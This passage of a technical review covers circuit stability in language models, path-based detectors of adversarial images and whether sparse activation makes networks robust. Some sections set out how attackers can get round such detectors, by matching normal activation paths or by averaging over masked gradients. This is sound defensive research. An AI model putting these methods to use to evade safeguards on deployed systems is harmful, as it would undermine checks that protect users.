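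If any of these circuits passes the completeness test, as the 200 units in Llama did, that is good evidence that the model depends on it. But self-repair can make a correct circuit fail, so a failed test doesn't show whether the circuit is correct.

### Reworded and harder prompts

Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about agreement in GPT-2 small, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on templates in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. They conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task.

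Rewording an instruction does not always change a model's circuit much. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that rate or classify text. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, so rewording made no more difference than drawing new examples. When the labels in the prompt were also renamed, the overlap was lower, between 39% and 56% in one comparison, depending on how many edges the circuits kept.

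The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rewording an instruction does not change the text being judged, while a new template changes the sentence whose grammar the model has to process. The first study also compared circuits from single prompts, which are noisier than averaged circuits.

*Query Circuits* (2025) finds a circuit for a single user question by paraphrasing the question, extracting a circuit for each version and keeping the most faithful one. For one question, with a limit of 500 edges per circuit, 66 edges appeared in all the circuits compared. The paper takes these as evidence of a shared core, but the other edges, up to 434 per circuit, were not common to all of them. Picking the best of many circuits would raise the faithfulness score even if the circuits differed only by chance, so testing the chosen circuit on a new paraphrase would be safer.

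Low overlap does not prove that a circuit fails elsewhere, since several different circuits can produce the same behaviour. The direct test is to take a circuit from one kind of prompt and intervene on it in another. Yao and colleagues did this with their 18 units and one head:

| Prompts | Effect of averaging the circuit out | Effect of swapping its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original form, "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
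| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit therefore works well beyond the template that produced it, but it failed when the prompt ended in an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The eight units at the end of the prompt may depend on the last word being a noun.

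Adding a clause or an adverb also makes a prompt somewhat harder, but these tests cover only one simple rule of grammar. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) proposes a broader measure based on how consistent a model's circuit is across the subtasks of a task. Sun argues that this consistency helps characterise how well the model generalises. Prompting a model to reason step by step can make its circuit more consistent.

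Circuit stability differs from the model's robustness. The adverb result means that the 18 units no longer account for the choice of verb, whether or not the model still chooses correctly. A model can also keep giving the right answer while its circuit changes. Pythia-1B had mastered agreement by step 2,000. Two heads in its last layer carried most of the information about grammatical number early in training, but by step 18,000 a head two layers below had become the most important.

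## What adversarial inputs do to the pathway

The circuit behind a correct answer can change. Several research groups have also asked whether a network uses an unusual pathway when an adversarial example causes it to give a wrong answer. If it does, a program could check the pathway and reject suspicious inputs.

This idea combines three claims that need separate evidence: adversarial inputs activate different pathways from ordinary inputs, a detector can reliably recognise the difference, and the difference causes the error.

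### Working back from the output

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, call their version of a critical pathway the effective path. They extract it from a single run of the unchanged network:

1. Start at the output unit of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each activation that enters the unit by the weight of its connection. Keep the fewest connections whose products add up to at least a share $\theta$ of the unit's total, normally half.
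3. Repeat step 2 for every unit that a kept connection comes from, layer by layer, until the input is reached.

For a unit with total $n$, incoming activations $a_k$ and weights $w_k$, step 2 looks for the smallest set $K$ that meets the condition:

$$\min_K |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{k \in K} a_k w_k \ge \theta\, n$$

In the three-unit network at input (1, 0.5), the output is 4.6, so with $\theta$ = 0.5 the kept connections must contribute at least 2.3. The connection from $h_1$ contributes 4.5, which is enough on its own. The total inside $h_1$ is 1.5, with 2 from $x_1$ and −0.5 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ is also enough on its own. The effective path is therefore $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$.

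Inactive units contribute nothing, so they are never on the path. The path is also always connected, unlike a list of top-scoring units. But the method ignores negative contributions, even when they cancel most of what the kept connections contribute. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* that effective paths may be incomplete for this reason.

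An adversarial example can leave the effective path unchanged. Moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6) changed the small network's label from A to B, but the effective path is still $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$. Larger classifiers have a separate output unit for each class, so comparing an adversarial image with its original would always show a difference in at least the last step of the path. Qiu and colleagues instead compare the adversarial image with images from the class that the network predicts.

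To do this, they merge the effective paths of all correctly classified training images in a class. If $S$ is the set of connections on one image's path and $\tilde{S}_c$ is the merged set for the predicted class $c$, the match is

$$J = \frac{|S \cap \tilde{S}_c|}{|S|}$$

If 900 of the 1,000 connections on an image's path are also in the class path, the match is 0.9. A low match marks the image as suspicious.

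The comparison is useful only if the class paths differ. In LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the paths for different digits had an average pairwise overlap of about 0.5 (Jaccard similarity). The path for 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 0.35, and the paths for 5 and 8 had one of the highest overlaps, at 0.6.

### Detection scores from 2019 and 2020

The match was almost always 1 for ordinary digits outside the training set and mostly lower for adversarial digits. In larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculated the match for each layer. For adversarial images, it fell most where AlexNet's convolutional layers meet its fully connected ones, and in the last several layers of ResNet-50.

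They also extracted a second path, starting from the class that the network ranked second. For an adversarial image, this is often the original class, so the second path fits its class better than it does for an ordinary image. The final score combines both:

$$\tilde{J} = \sum_l \omega_l J_l - \sum_l \omega'_l J'_l$$

Here $J_l$ and $J'_l$ are the matches of the first and second path in layer $l$. Qiu and colleagues fitted the nonnegative weights $\omega_l$ and $\omega'_l$ on a tenth of the adversarial images and kept the rest for evaluation.

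Qiu and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five of the attacks aimed for any wrong label, including FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient, BIM, which takes many, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that still works. For these five, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet. On ImageNet photographs it was mostly 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, and BIM was the hardest to detect, at 0.82. A Carlini–Wagner attack that aimed for one particular wrong label was easier to detect in AlexNet, with an AUC of 0.94. They attribute this to the larger changes such an attack needs. For a sixth attack, which pastes a conspicuous patch onto the image, the AUC reached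 0.9 when the patch was half the scale of the image.

Wang and colleagues had already used their routing gates, learned separately for each image, to detect adversarial examples in 2018. Their detector takes the gate values as input, 1,152 for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50. When Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches on AlexNet, a linear detector based on effective paths beat the best detector based on gates, except on patches and random images. In a two-dimensional plot of the gate values, ordinary images and images from untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, lay almost on top of each other. Extracting the gates also took 106 seconds per image, compared with 1.4 seconds for a full effective path.

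*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with four of the same authors, made the detector faster. Its reported AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the original effective path and 0.85 for routing gates. The average score rose from 0.86 when the share $\theta$ was 0.1 to 0.94 at 0.5, then fell to 0.91 at 0.9, where the class paths overlapped more. In AlexNet, using only the last three layers gave virtually the same accuracy as using all eight.

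The useful part of the signal is thus close to the output, which suggests that a poor match with the class path might indicate any doubtful prediction, not only an attack. The class paths come only from correctly classified images, and Gan and colleagues note that the network gives its top two classes nearly equal confidence on the Carlini–Wagner images. Comparing these with ordinary images that the network misclassifies, or classifies with equally low confidence, would show whether the path distinguishes attacks from other doubtful predictions.

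A later result supports this suspicion. Fooling images are meaningless patterns that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. When Zhao and colleagues used effective paths to detect them, the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.54 in all five networks, no better than guessing. They explain that an anomalous image predicted as confidently as an ordinary one has a similar effective path. An input that looks nothing like the training images can therefore still have a normal path.

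### Paths chosen because they detect anomalies

Zhao and colleagues define their own paths by how well they detect anomalies. A "critical detection path" is a single chain with one unit per layer, or one channel averaged over the image in a convolutional layer. The search for each class works as follows:

1. Pick a random chain and record its activations on the training images of the class.
2. Fit a small sphere around these activations, allowing a few to lie outside. The distance from its centre shows how unusual a new image is.
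3. Score a mixture of ordinary and anomalous images. Set the cutoff so that 95% of the ordinary ones pass, and count the share of anomalies that the cutoff catches.
4. Replace one unit with another from the same layer, and keep the change if the share rises.

The search tries 5,000 replacements per chain, and the detector combines the votes of 21 chains. These chains are critical to the detector, but the search does not require them to contribute to the network's prediction.

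The table gives the share of Carlini–Wagner images detected when 5% of ordinary images raise a false alarm. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The search used examples of all five attacks in the study for the third column and only FGSM examples for the last.

| Network and images | Effective path | Detection paths, all attacks | Detection paths, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 77% | 83% | 57% |
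| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 95% | 83% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 39% | 85% | 31% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 97% | 99.7% | 88% |
| ResNet-20, SVHN | 52% | 60% | 18% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that paths selected with FGSM generalise well to other attacks. This does not hold for either ResNet, where detection fell by more than 40 percentage points (last column). When only FGSM was used to select paths, the new method caught fewer adversarial images than effective paths did in four of the five networks. That comparison may not be like for like, because the weights of an effective-path detector can also be fitted to several attacks. The scores in the third column may also be too high, because the ordinary images used to choose the chains came from the test set.

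Even the better scores would be hard to use in practice. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for at most one correct detection.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods by drawing random chains from the merged effective paths and applying their sphere test to the activations along them. This caught every fooling image in all five networks, whereas matching the connections had caught less than 9%. So the images used roughly the normal connections but activated the units on them to an abnormal degree. Whether their paths count as different depends on whether a path is defined by which units are on it or by how strongly those units respond.

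### Where the paths part and merge

A detection score does not show where in the network an adversarial image goes wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a visual tool to find the place, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended it under the same title. They call the pathway of an image its datapath and define it as the solution of

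$$\min_{N_s \subseteq N}\ \big(p(x) - p(x;\, N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|N_s|$$

where $N$ is the set of all units, $p(x)$ is the full network's prediction and $p(x; N_s)$ is the prediction when only the units in $N_s$ are considered. The number $\lambda$ is a price per unit. (The 2018 version squares $|N_s|$.) This is the pruning objective again, so the resulting datapath need not be the one that the full network used.

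Liu and colleagues made the problem manageable by selecting whole channels, one layer at a time, and using gradient times activation to estimate the effect of removing them. Their main example was a set of 11 panda photographs whose adversarial versions ResNet-101 classified as guenon monkeys. The activations along the datapaths were almost identical for the original and adversarial images in the early layers. The similarity then dropped sharply at one layer and kept falling to about zero near the output.

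Liu and colleagues also looked for the point in the network where an adversarial image begins to resemble the class it is mistaken for. They found no obvious merging point in VGG-16, which classified one of the altered pandas as a beagle. The network gave "beagle" a probability of only 0.46 for that image, compared with 0.75 to 1.0 for real beagles. They suggest that the panda and beagle images never truly merged.

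Cao and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the objective, which can have several solutions. In a small network, they found two equally good datapaths for the same image of a deer, each with a different channel that detected a deer's head. Two images can therefore appear to take different routes only because the search happened to choose different channels. Their remedy is to extract the datapaths one after another and penalise differences:

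$$\min_{z \in [0,1]^n}\ \big(p(x) - p(x;\, z)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|z| + \gamma \sum_j \lVert z - z^{(j)} \rVert_2$$

Here $z$ contains one gate per channel, the $z^{(j)}$ are the datapaths already extracted for the other images, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours overlap with both the original image and the target class, so overlap alone is not very informative. The relevant comparison is which of the two the adversarial datapath is closer to in each layer.

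With this version, the datapath of an adversarial panda diverged from the normal panda's and later merged with a monkey's. To find out how common this is, Cao and colleagues created adversarial versions of ten images from each of 100 classes and compared each misclassified one with 20 images from the class it was mistaken for. They counted the pattern as present if the adversarial datapath became steadily more similar to the target's, relative to the original's, through each of the last eight layers. For the target image with the most similar datapath, this happened in 4.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% when using the gates of Wang and colleagues.

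The criterion is strict, since a single small reversal in eight layers fails it, so many other images may diverge and merge less regularly. But the result does not show that the pattern is typical. Cao and colleagues also used the higher rate as evidence that their extraction method was better, which assumes that the pattern is real.

### Whether the changed path causes the error

Changed activations trivially cause the error, because the input can affect the output only through them. Copying all the activations at one depth from the original image into the adversarial run would always restore the original label. The more specific claim about pathways is that a small set of units causes the error, and that correcting only those units would restore the label.

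The three-unit network passes this test. When the input changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6), $h_1$ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and $h_3$ stays at 0.5. Resetting $h_1$ to 1.5 restores the output to 4.6 and the label to A. A single unit causes the error even though the effective path doesn't change, so an adversarial error doesn't require a different path.

An expert produced the explanations in the datapath study by tracing contributions back through ResNet-101. In the adversarial panda, a channel that detects edges between black and white did not respond to the outline of one ear, and a later channel then did not detect the ear. Other channels responded to something like a monkey's eye in the same corner of the picture, and then to a monkey's face. In a second example, the network did not detect a cannon's wheel but did detect a racket's net and throat.

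These accounts are plausible, but Cao and colleagues describe several of the steps as speculation. The expert had also been on the team that designed the attack, and had already evaluated the tool's earlier version on the same two images. A direct test would be to restore the edge channel's normal activation in the adversarial run and check whether the network's output returns to "panda".

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness via Critical Attacking Route*, a 2021 paper by another group led by Li, presents a method for finding the units through which an attack acts. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method passes a gradient-based measure of influence from layer to layer and selects the units with high gradients. This is a reasonable way to find where a small disturbance would have a large effect. But a unit can have a large gradient and contribute nothing to the current output, as with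 $h_2$, so the route does not by itself explain how the network reached its wrong answer.

Bai and colleagues observed that adversarial inputs over-activate some channels, and in 2021 they introduced channel-wise activation suppressing, which turns those channels down. If those channels cause errors, suppressing them should make the network more robust. An attack used to test this has to treat the suppression step as part of the network and compute gradients through it. Otherwise, any gain in robustness may come from gradient masking.

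*CIFS* (2021) compared channels in the last layer before the class scores, in networks with and without adversarial training. It found that adversarial training made the activations on adversarial images resemble those on ordinary images, with more activity in channels that support the correct class and less in channels that count against it. The paper cites this as a reason to adjust channels directly.

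However, the class scores in these networks are a weighted sum of the channel averages in that layer. If the averages for an adversarial image match those for the original, the scores must match too. Finding similar activations there is therefore nearly the same as finding that the network is robust, and it doesn't show which earlier change made the network robust. Changing only selected channels in an earlier layer, with all the weights fixed, would provide stronger evidence.

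### Attacks that aim for a normal path

An attacker who knows about a path-based detector can look for an image that is misclassified but has a normal path. The evidence above doesn't rule out such images. Older detectors give reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues mention that another team defeated one, MagNet, by allowing slightly larger changes. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, MagNet detected 5.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images in LeNet, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

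Of the path-based detectors described here, only Ptolemy has a reported test against an attack designed to defeat it. Selecting connections is a matter of ranking and cutoffs, which have no useful gradient, so Gan and colleagues gave the attack a smoother goal. It takes an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and changes the original $x$ by $\delta$ to make the activations of the two as similar as possible:

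$$\min_\delta \sum_i \lVert z_i(x + \delta) - z_i(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the activations in layer $i$. The attack tries five target images from different classes and keeps the result with the smallest remaining difference. Gan and colleagues ran it on AlexNet and varied how many layers it tried to match. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, but the detector still recognised many of the images. They conclude that the detector withstands adaptive attacks.

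That conclusion is too strong, because the attack's task was harder than necessary. Two images with the same activations have the same path, but images with quite different activations can also share a path. An attacker needs only a path that matches the class well enough to pass. Using the smooth substitute gradients of Athalye and colleagues, an attacker could optimize for a wrong label and a good match at the same time, without imitating any particular image. Gan and colleagues leave to future work the search for images that meet the exact path condition.

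Their attack also had no limit on the size of the change. The mean squared change averaged 0.007, which would be about 21 brightness levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value if the scale runs from 0 to 1. That may well be visible, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would do against an attack with a strict limit.

Qiu and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the effective path, and according to their overview of earlier defences, routing gates were tested only on targeted attacks under one measure of distance. The scores from 2018 to 2020 are therefore mainly of historical interest, because the attacks ignored the detector. In the 2025 study, Zhao and colleagues also report no attack aimed at their own method, and all five attacks they used date from 2018 or earlier. Their method might even be easier to defeat than the effective path, because it uses the distance from the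 centre of a sphere, which changes smoothly with the activations and so gives an attacker a gradient to follow.

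## Whether sparse activation makes a network robust

A detector leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before and tries to catch the inputs that fool it. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a network with few active units is harder to fool in the first place. The argument for it has four premises:

1. While the active set stays fixed, a change to the input moves the output by at most the length of the gradient times the length of the change.
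2. Fewer active units make the gradient shorter.
3. The active set stays fixed under every permitted change.
4. The robustness measured in experiments does not come from gradient masking.

Premise 1 is true of any linear function, so it needs no experiment. The other three can each fail.

### The premises on the three-unit network

At the input (1, 0.5), the gradient of the three-unit network is (6.2, −2.8), with length 6.80. By the earlier formula for local linearity, the active set stays the same until the input has moved a distance of 0.354, when $h_3$ could switch off. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can move the input point at most 0.141, so premises 1 and 3 both hold for this attack.

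The output is 4.6, and the label changes at 4. The shortest change that alters the label therefore has length 0.6/6.80, or 0.088.

Premise 2 is less well supported. The table shows the effect of removing one of the two active units while keeping the threshold at 4.

| Active units | Length of gradient | Output | Shortest change that alters the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_3$ | 6.80 | 4.6 | 0.088 |
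| $h_1$ only | 6.71 | 4.5 | 0.075 |
| $h_3$ only | 0.28 | 0.1 | Label already wrong |

Removing $h_3$ halves the number of active units but shortens the gradient by only 1.4%. It also brings the output closer to the threshold, so a slightly smaller change to the input can flip the sparser network's prediction. Removing $h_1$ shortens the gradient by 96%, but $h_1$ also supplied nearly all of the output.

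Removing a unit can make the output more sensitive. Without $h_3$, the slope with respect to $x_2$ goes from −2.8 to −3, because $h_3$ had partly cancelled the other unit's effect.

Premise 2 is more plausible as an average over many units. If the units' gradients had equal lengths and unrelated directions, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of units, so halving the active units would shorten the sum by about 29%. But training can undo this by enlarging the remaining weights. Sparsity makes a prediction more robust only if it removes directions the output is sensitive to and keeps most of the margin between the labels.

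### Keeping silent units silent

Premise 3 is too strict for a large network. Among thousands of units, one is almost always close to switching on or off, so even a tiny change to the input can change the active set. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) relaxes the premise by requiring only that a chosen group of inactive units stays inactive. All the other units can switch on or off.

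A silent unit $i$ with weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, in a layer whose input is $t$, stays silent as long as that input moves by no more than

$$d_i = \frac{|w_i \cdot t + b_i|}{\lVert w_i \rVert_2}$$

Suppose four silent units have distances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.01. Requiring all four to stay silent gives a radius of 0.01, while requiring only the first three gives 0.4. Within the radius, the network computes exactly the same function as a smaller network without the units required to stay silent. That function can still be nonlinear, so this result differs from the local linearity of ReLU networks.

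The smaller network is useful because its outputs can change less. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change, and deleting rows and columns never increases it. "Local Lipschitz" in the paper's title refers to a limit of this kind on how fast the output can change near one input. If $L_k$ is the norm of layer $k$ after the deletions, and $d_k$ is the smallest distance among the units that must stay silent there, no change shorter than

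$$r = \min\left\{\ \min_k \frac{d_k}{L_1 \cdots L_{k-1}},\ \ \frac{M}{2\,\lVert A \rVert_2\, L_1 \cdots L_K}\ \right\}$$

can alter the label. Here $K$ is the number of hidden layers, $A$ holds the output weights, and $M$ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. The first term guarantees that the chosen units stay silent, and the second that the output does not move far enough to change the label. (In the paper's corollary for ReLU networks, the first term also divides by layer $k$'s own norm, but the lemma behind it does not.)

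In the three-unit network at (1, 0.5), the only silent unit is $h_2$, which stays silent within a distance of 0.671. This is nearly twice the distance within which the whole active set is fixed, because it allows $h_3$ to switch off. With a single output and a fixed threshold, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. The norms of the full network then give a distance of 0.040 within which the label cannot change. Leaving $h_2$ out of both layers raises this to 0.087, close to the exact distance of 0.088. The published formula keeps all the output weights, which would give only 0.045.

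Requiring more units to stay silent lowers the norms but shortens the distance over which the units' silence is guaranteed. Trying every combination of layer sizes would take too long, so Muthukumar and Sulam search over the radius instead. For each candidate radius, they go through the network layer by layer, keep as many units silent as that radius allows, and use the reduced norm to bound the change that reaches the next layer. If the final bound is within the margin, they try a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. They prove that this search finds the largest radius their formula can certify, up to a small tolerance.

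A low share of active units is therefore not enough, because the certificate also depends on how far the silent units are from switching on. If 95% of units are silent but most are barely below zero, the certificate can use few of them.

Muthukumar and Sulam report that accounting for silent units tightens the limit on sensitivity two- to threefold in typical settings. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 500 units to classify handwritten digits or photographs of house numbers, and varied the strength of a penalty that pushes the weight vectors in each layer towards right angles to one another. With the penalty, their method certified more digit images than the two other methods tested and was among the best on house numbers. An existing method called RecurJac did better when there was no penalty.

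These results concern how much robustness the method can prove in a given network. They don't compare networks trained to different levels of activation sparsity, so they don't test whether greater sparsity makes a network more robust. Unlike attack tests, the certificates hold for every change within the radius and don't depend on an attack finding a useful gradient, so gradient masking cannot inflate them.

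The paper also bounds a network's error on new data under attack. The bound includes a term that grows with the number of weights, and Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge that the bound is vacuous when a network has far more weights than training examples, as large networks often do.

### Certificates for sparse projections

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) concerns a different kind of sparsity from sparse activation. A fixed linear step, $z = Wx$, compresses each image into a shorter list of features before it reaches the classifier. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) chooses features that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible, and each feature usually depends on every pixel. Sparse PCA makes each feature depend on only some of the pixels.

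If the classifier after this step is also linear, with weights $u$ and a margin $m(x)$, the exact distances to the nearest change of label are

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert W^\top u \rVert_1}, \qquad \varepsilon_2(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert W^\top u \rVert_2}$$

The first limits the change to each pixel and the second limits the total length of the change. The vector $W^\top u$ is the gradient, so both are cases of premise 1 with no active set to change. The three-unit network behaves the same way around (1, 0.5). Its margin there is 0.6 and its absolute slopes add up to 9, so changing each input by less than 0.6/9, or about 0.067, cannot alter its label.

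The zeros here are in $W$, so this is weight sparsity. A feature that depends on only ten of 784 pixels is still non-zero on almost every image. The certificates therefore apply to networks whose features may all be active, and they provide no evidence about activation sparsity.

Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in $W$ shrink both norms and so enlarge both distances. This is plausible for changes limited per pixel. The absolute weights of a feature (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) sum to 2, while those of (1, 0, 0, 0) sum to 1. But both features have length 1, and the paper's definition of sparse PCA fixes every feature at that length. Zeros therefore don't shorten a feature, because its other weights grow to keep the length at 1.

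The general argument fails for changes limited by total length. Ordinary PCA features are at right angles to one another, so the largest stretching factor of $W$ is 1. Sparse features of length 1 need not be at right angles, so their largest factor can exceed 1 but can't be below it. A particular classifier may still be more robust with sparse features, but the bound doesn't predict this.

If the classifier after the projection is nonlinear, the theory gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, which is the norm of $W$ times the classifier's maximum rate of change. Steunou and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network after the projection on handwritten digits and on a two-class task with small photographs. They report that accuracy fell more slowly under attack with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA, and that accuracy on unaltered images remained competitive.

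### Random silencing

Theory does not settle whether sparse activation can make a network robust in practice. Two defences forced more units to be inactive in order to make networks robust, and both seemed to work at first.

Dhillon and colleagues introduced stochastic activation pruning in 2018. Each time the network runs, the method randomly sets some activations to zero, choosing small ones more often, and scales up the rest to compensate. Each time an attacker computes the gradient, it therefore comes from a different subnetwork.

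The small network shows why this does not stop an informed attacker. At (1, 0.5), $h_1$ is 1.5 and $h_3$ is 0.5. Suppose each run keeps one of them, with a probability proportional to its activation, and divides its activation by that probability. Three quarters of the runs keep $h_1$ and have a gradient of (8, −4). The other quarter keep $h_3$ and have a gradient of (0.8, 0.8). No single run gives the attacker the original network's gradient of (6.2, −2.8), but the average does, since 0.75 × (8, −4) + 0.25 × (0.8, 0.8) = (6.2, −2.8).

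Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging in their 2018 study of masked gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) cites their result as the reason that defences with random layers, including stochastic activation pruning, remain vulnerable. The randomness made the gradient noisy but did not remove the adversarial examples.

### Jumps in place of slopes

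Xiao and colleagues wanted a defence that an attacker could not defeat by averaging or by substituting a smooth function. They replaced ReLU with k-winners-take-all, which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(z)_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A ReLU unit switches off smoothly because its output has already fallen to zero at the boundary. Under k-winners-take-all, a unit can switch off while its value is still large, which makes the network's output jump. In the three-unit network with $k$ = 1, for example, $h_1$ and $h_3$ both have a total of 0.4 at (0.6, 0.8). The output there jumps between about 1.2, where $h_1$ wins, and about 0.08, where $h_3$ wins, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

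Such jumps are very common in a wide network. Xiao and colleagues prove that the wider a layer with random weights is, the smaller the change in input needed to alter its set of winners. They also found that the networks can still be trained, apparently because a change in the weights alters the winners for only a few training examples at a time.

This defence contradicts premise 3 because k-winners-take-all depends on small changes altering the active set, while the argument from sparsity requires that set to stay fixed. Once the winners change, premise 1 no longer limits how far the output moves.

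The reported gains were substantial. The table shows results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The last column gives the accuracy under the most successful of five attacks.

| Training | Activation function | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
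| Ordinary | 10% of units kept | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | 20% of units kept | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | 10% of units kept | 78.9% | 50.7% |

On house numbers, where the permitted change was larger, adversarial training reached 56.9% under attack with 10% of units kept and 42.7% with ReLU.

Xiao and colleagues also checked for one warning sign of gradient masking described by Athalye and colleagues, in which an attack without access to the network beats attacks with full access. They did not find it, but the defence masks gradients by design, so the sign's absence offers little reassurance.

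*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluated k-winners-take-all because the defence relies on masked gradients, and if it had held up, it would have contradicted the view that masking is a fundamental flaw. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the re-evaluation used 400 steps of PGD, with the gradient estimated by a special averaging technique, and showed that the defence was vulnerable to attackers with full access to the model.

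Averaging over nearby inputs works here because it turns a jump in the output into a slope. Around (0.6, 0.8), some neighbouring points have outputs near 1.2 and others near 0.08. As the centre of the neighbourhood moves across the boundary, the average falls steadily, and an attack can follow it. The accuracies in the last column were therefore measured under weaker attacks and cannot support premise 4.

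An experiment in the original paper gave some reason to doubt that sparsity itself made the network robust. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose as the share of active units fell from 20% to about 10%, but dropped sharply when the share fell further. According to Xiao and colleagues, the jumps protect the network, and a layer of fixed width has fewer of them when fewer units are active, which exposes more of the gradient to the attacker. Accuracy on unaltered images also dropped in this range, so the drop under attack has more than one possible cause.

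### Corrupted images and wrong labels

The same operation may also help against non-adversarial changes. Li and colleagues, who counted the active units in T5, also trained transformers that keep only the $k$ largest activations in each feed-forward block. They report that these models were less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data, handled corrupted images better, and gave confidence levels that matched their accuracy more closely.

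Gradient masking cannot explain gains in robustness to blur or sensor noise, because these corruptions are not chosen using the network's gradients. But such gains are weak evidence of robustness to worst-case perturbations. Resistance to wrong labels is even less direct evidence, because it concerns errors in the training labels rather than changes to the input.

The two sets of results are compatible, because keeping only the strongest activations could suppress weak responses to noise and still leave adversarial examples that a careful enough attack can find.

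### Sparse gradients in spiking networks

More recent evidence comes from spiking neural networks, whose units, like biological neurons, send brief all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, report that some of these networks resist attacks without any added defence, and attribute this to gradients with many zero entries.

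Sparsity may bring some benefit, because a sparse gradient limits how much more a worst-case change to the inputs can move the output than a random one. If each of many inputs may change by $\varepsilon$, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient. The first amount is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the second, where $k$ is the number of non-zero slopes. The worst-case change can still be large, because the few remaining slopes can be steep.

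Luu and Luu tested this by changing the pooling layers, which shrink an image by summarising small patches. Max pooling passes on the largest value in a patch, so only that position receives a gradient. Average pooling spreads the gradient over the whole patch. About 38% of the gradient entries in the max pooling layers were zero, and switching to average pooling eliminated these zeros.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. SNN-RAT is an existing method that trains spiking networks for robustness, and its figures come from the original publication.

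| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT | 92.7% | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| SEW-ResNet50, max pooling | 73.3% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| SEW-ResNet50, average pooling | 75.3% | 49.9% | 33.3% |

With max pooling, the undefended network did much better under PGD than the defended one, but it misclassified over a quarter of unaltered images. Sparse gradients can explain only some of these errors, since switching to average pooling raised accuracy on unaltered images by just two percentage points. The switch also lowered accuracy under PGD by seven points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy on unaltered images was 38.9% with max pooling and 43.4% with average pooling.

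Spiking alone did not make a network robust. An older design, Spiking-ResNet34, reached 21.2% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and only 1.6% under PGD.

These results concern derivative sparsity, which is how many slopes are zero. Max pooling leaves some positions without a gradient even if the units there are active, so the comparison doesn't directly vary how many units are silent. The networks being compared also compute different functions, which could affect robustness in other ways.

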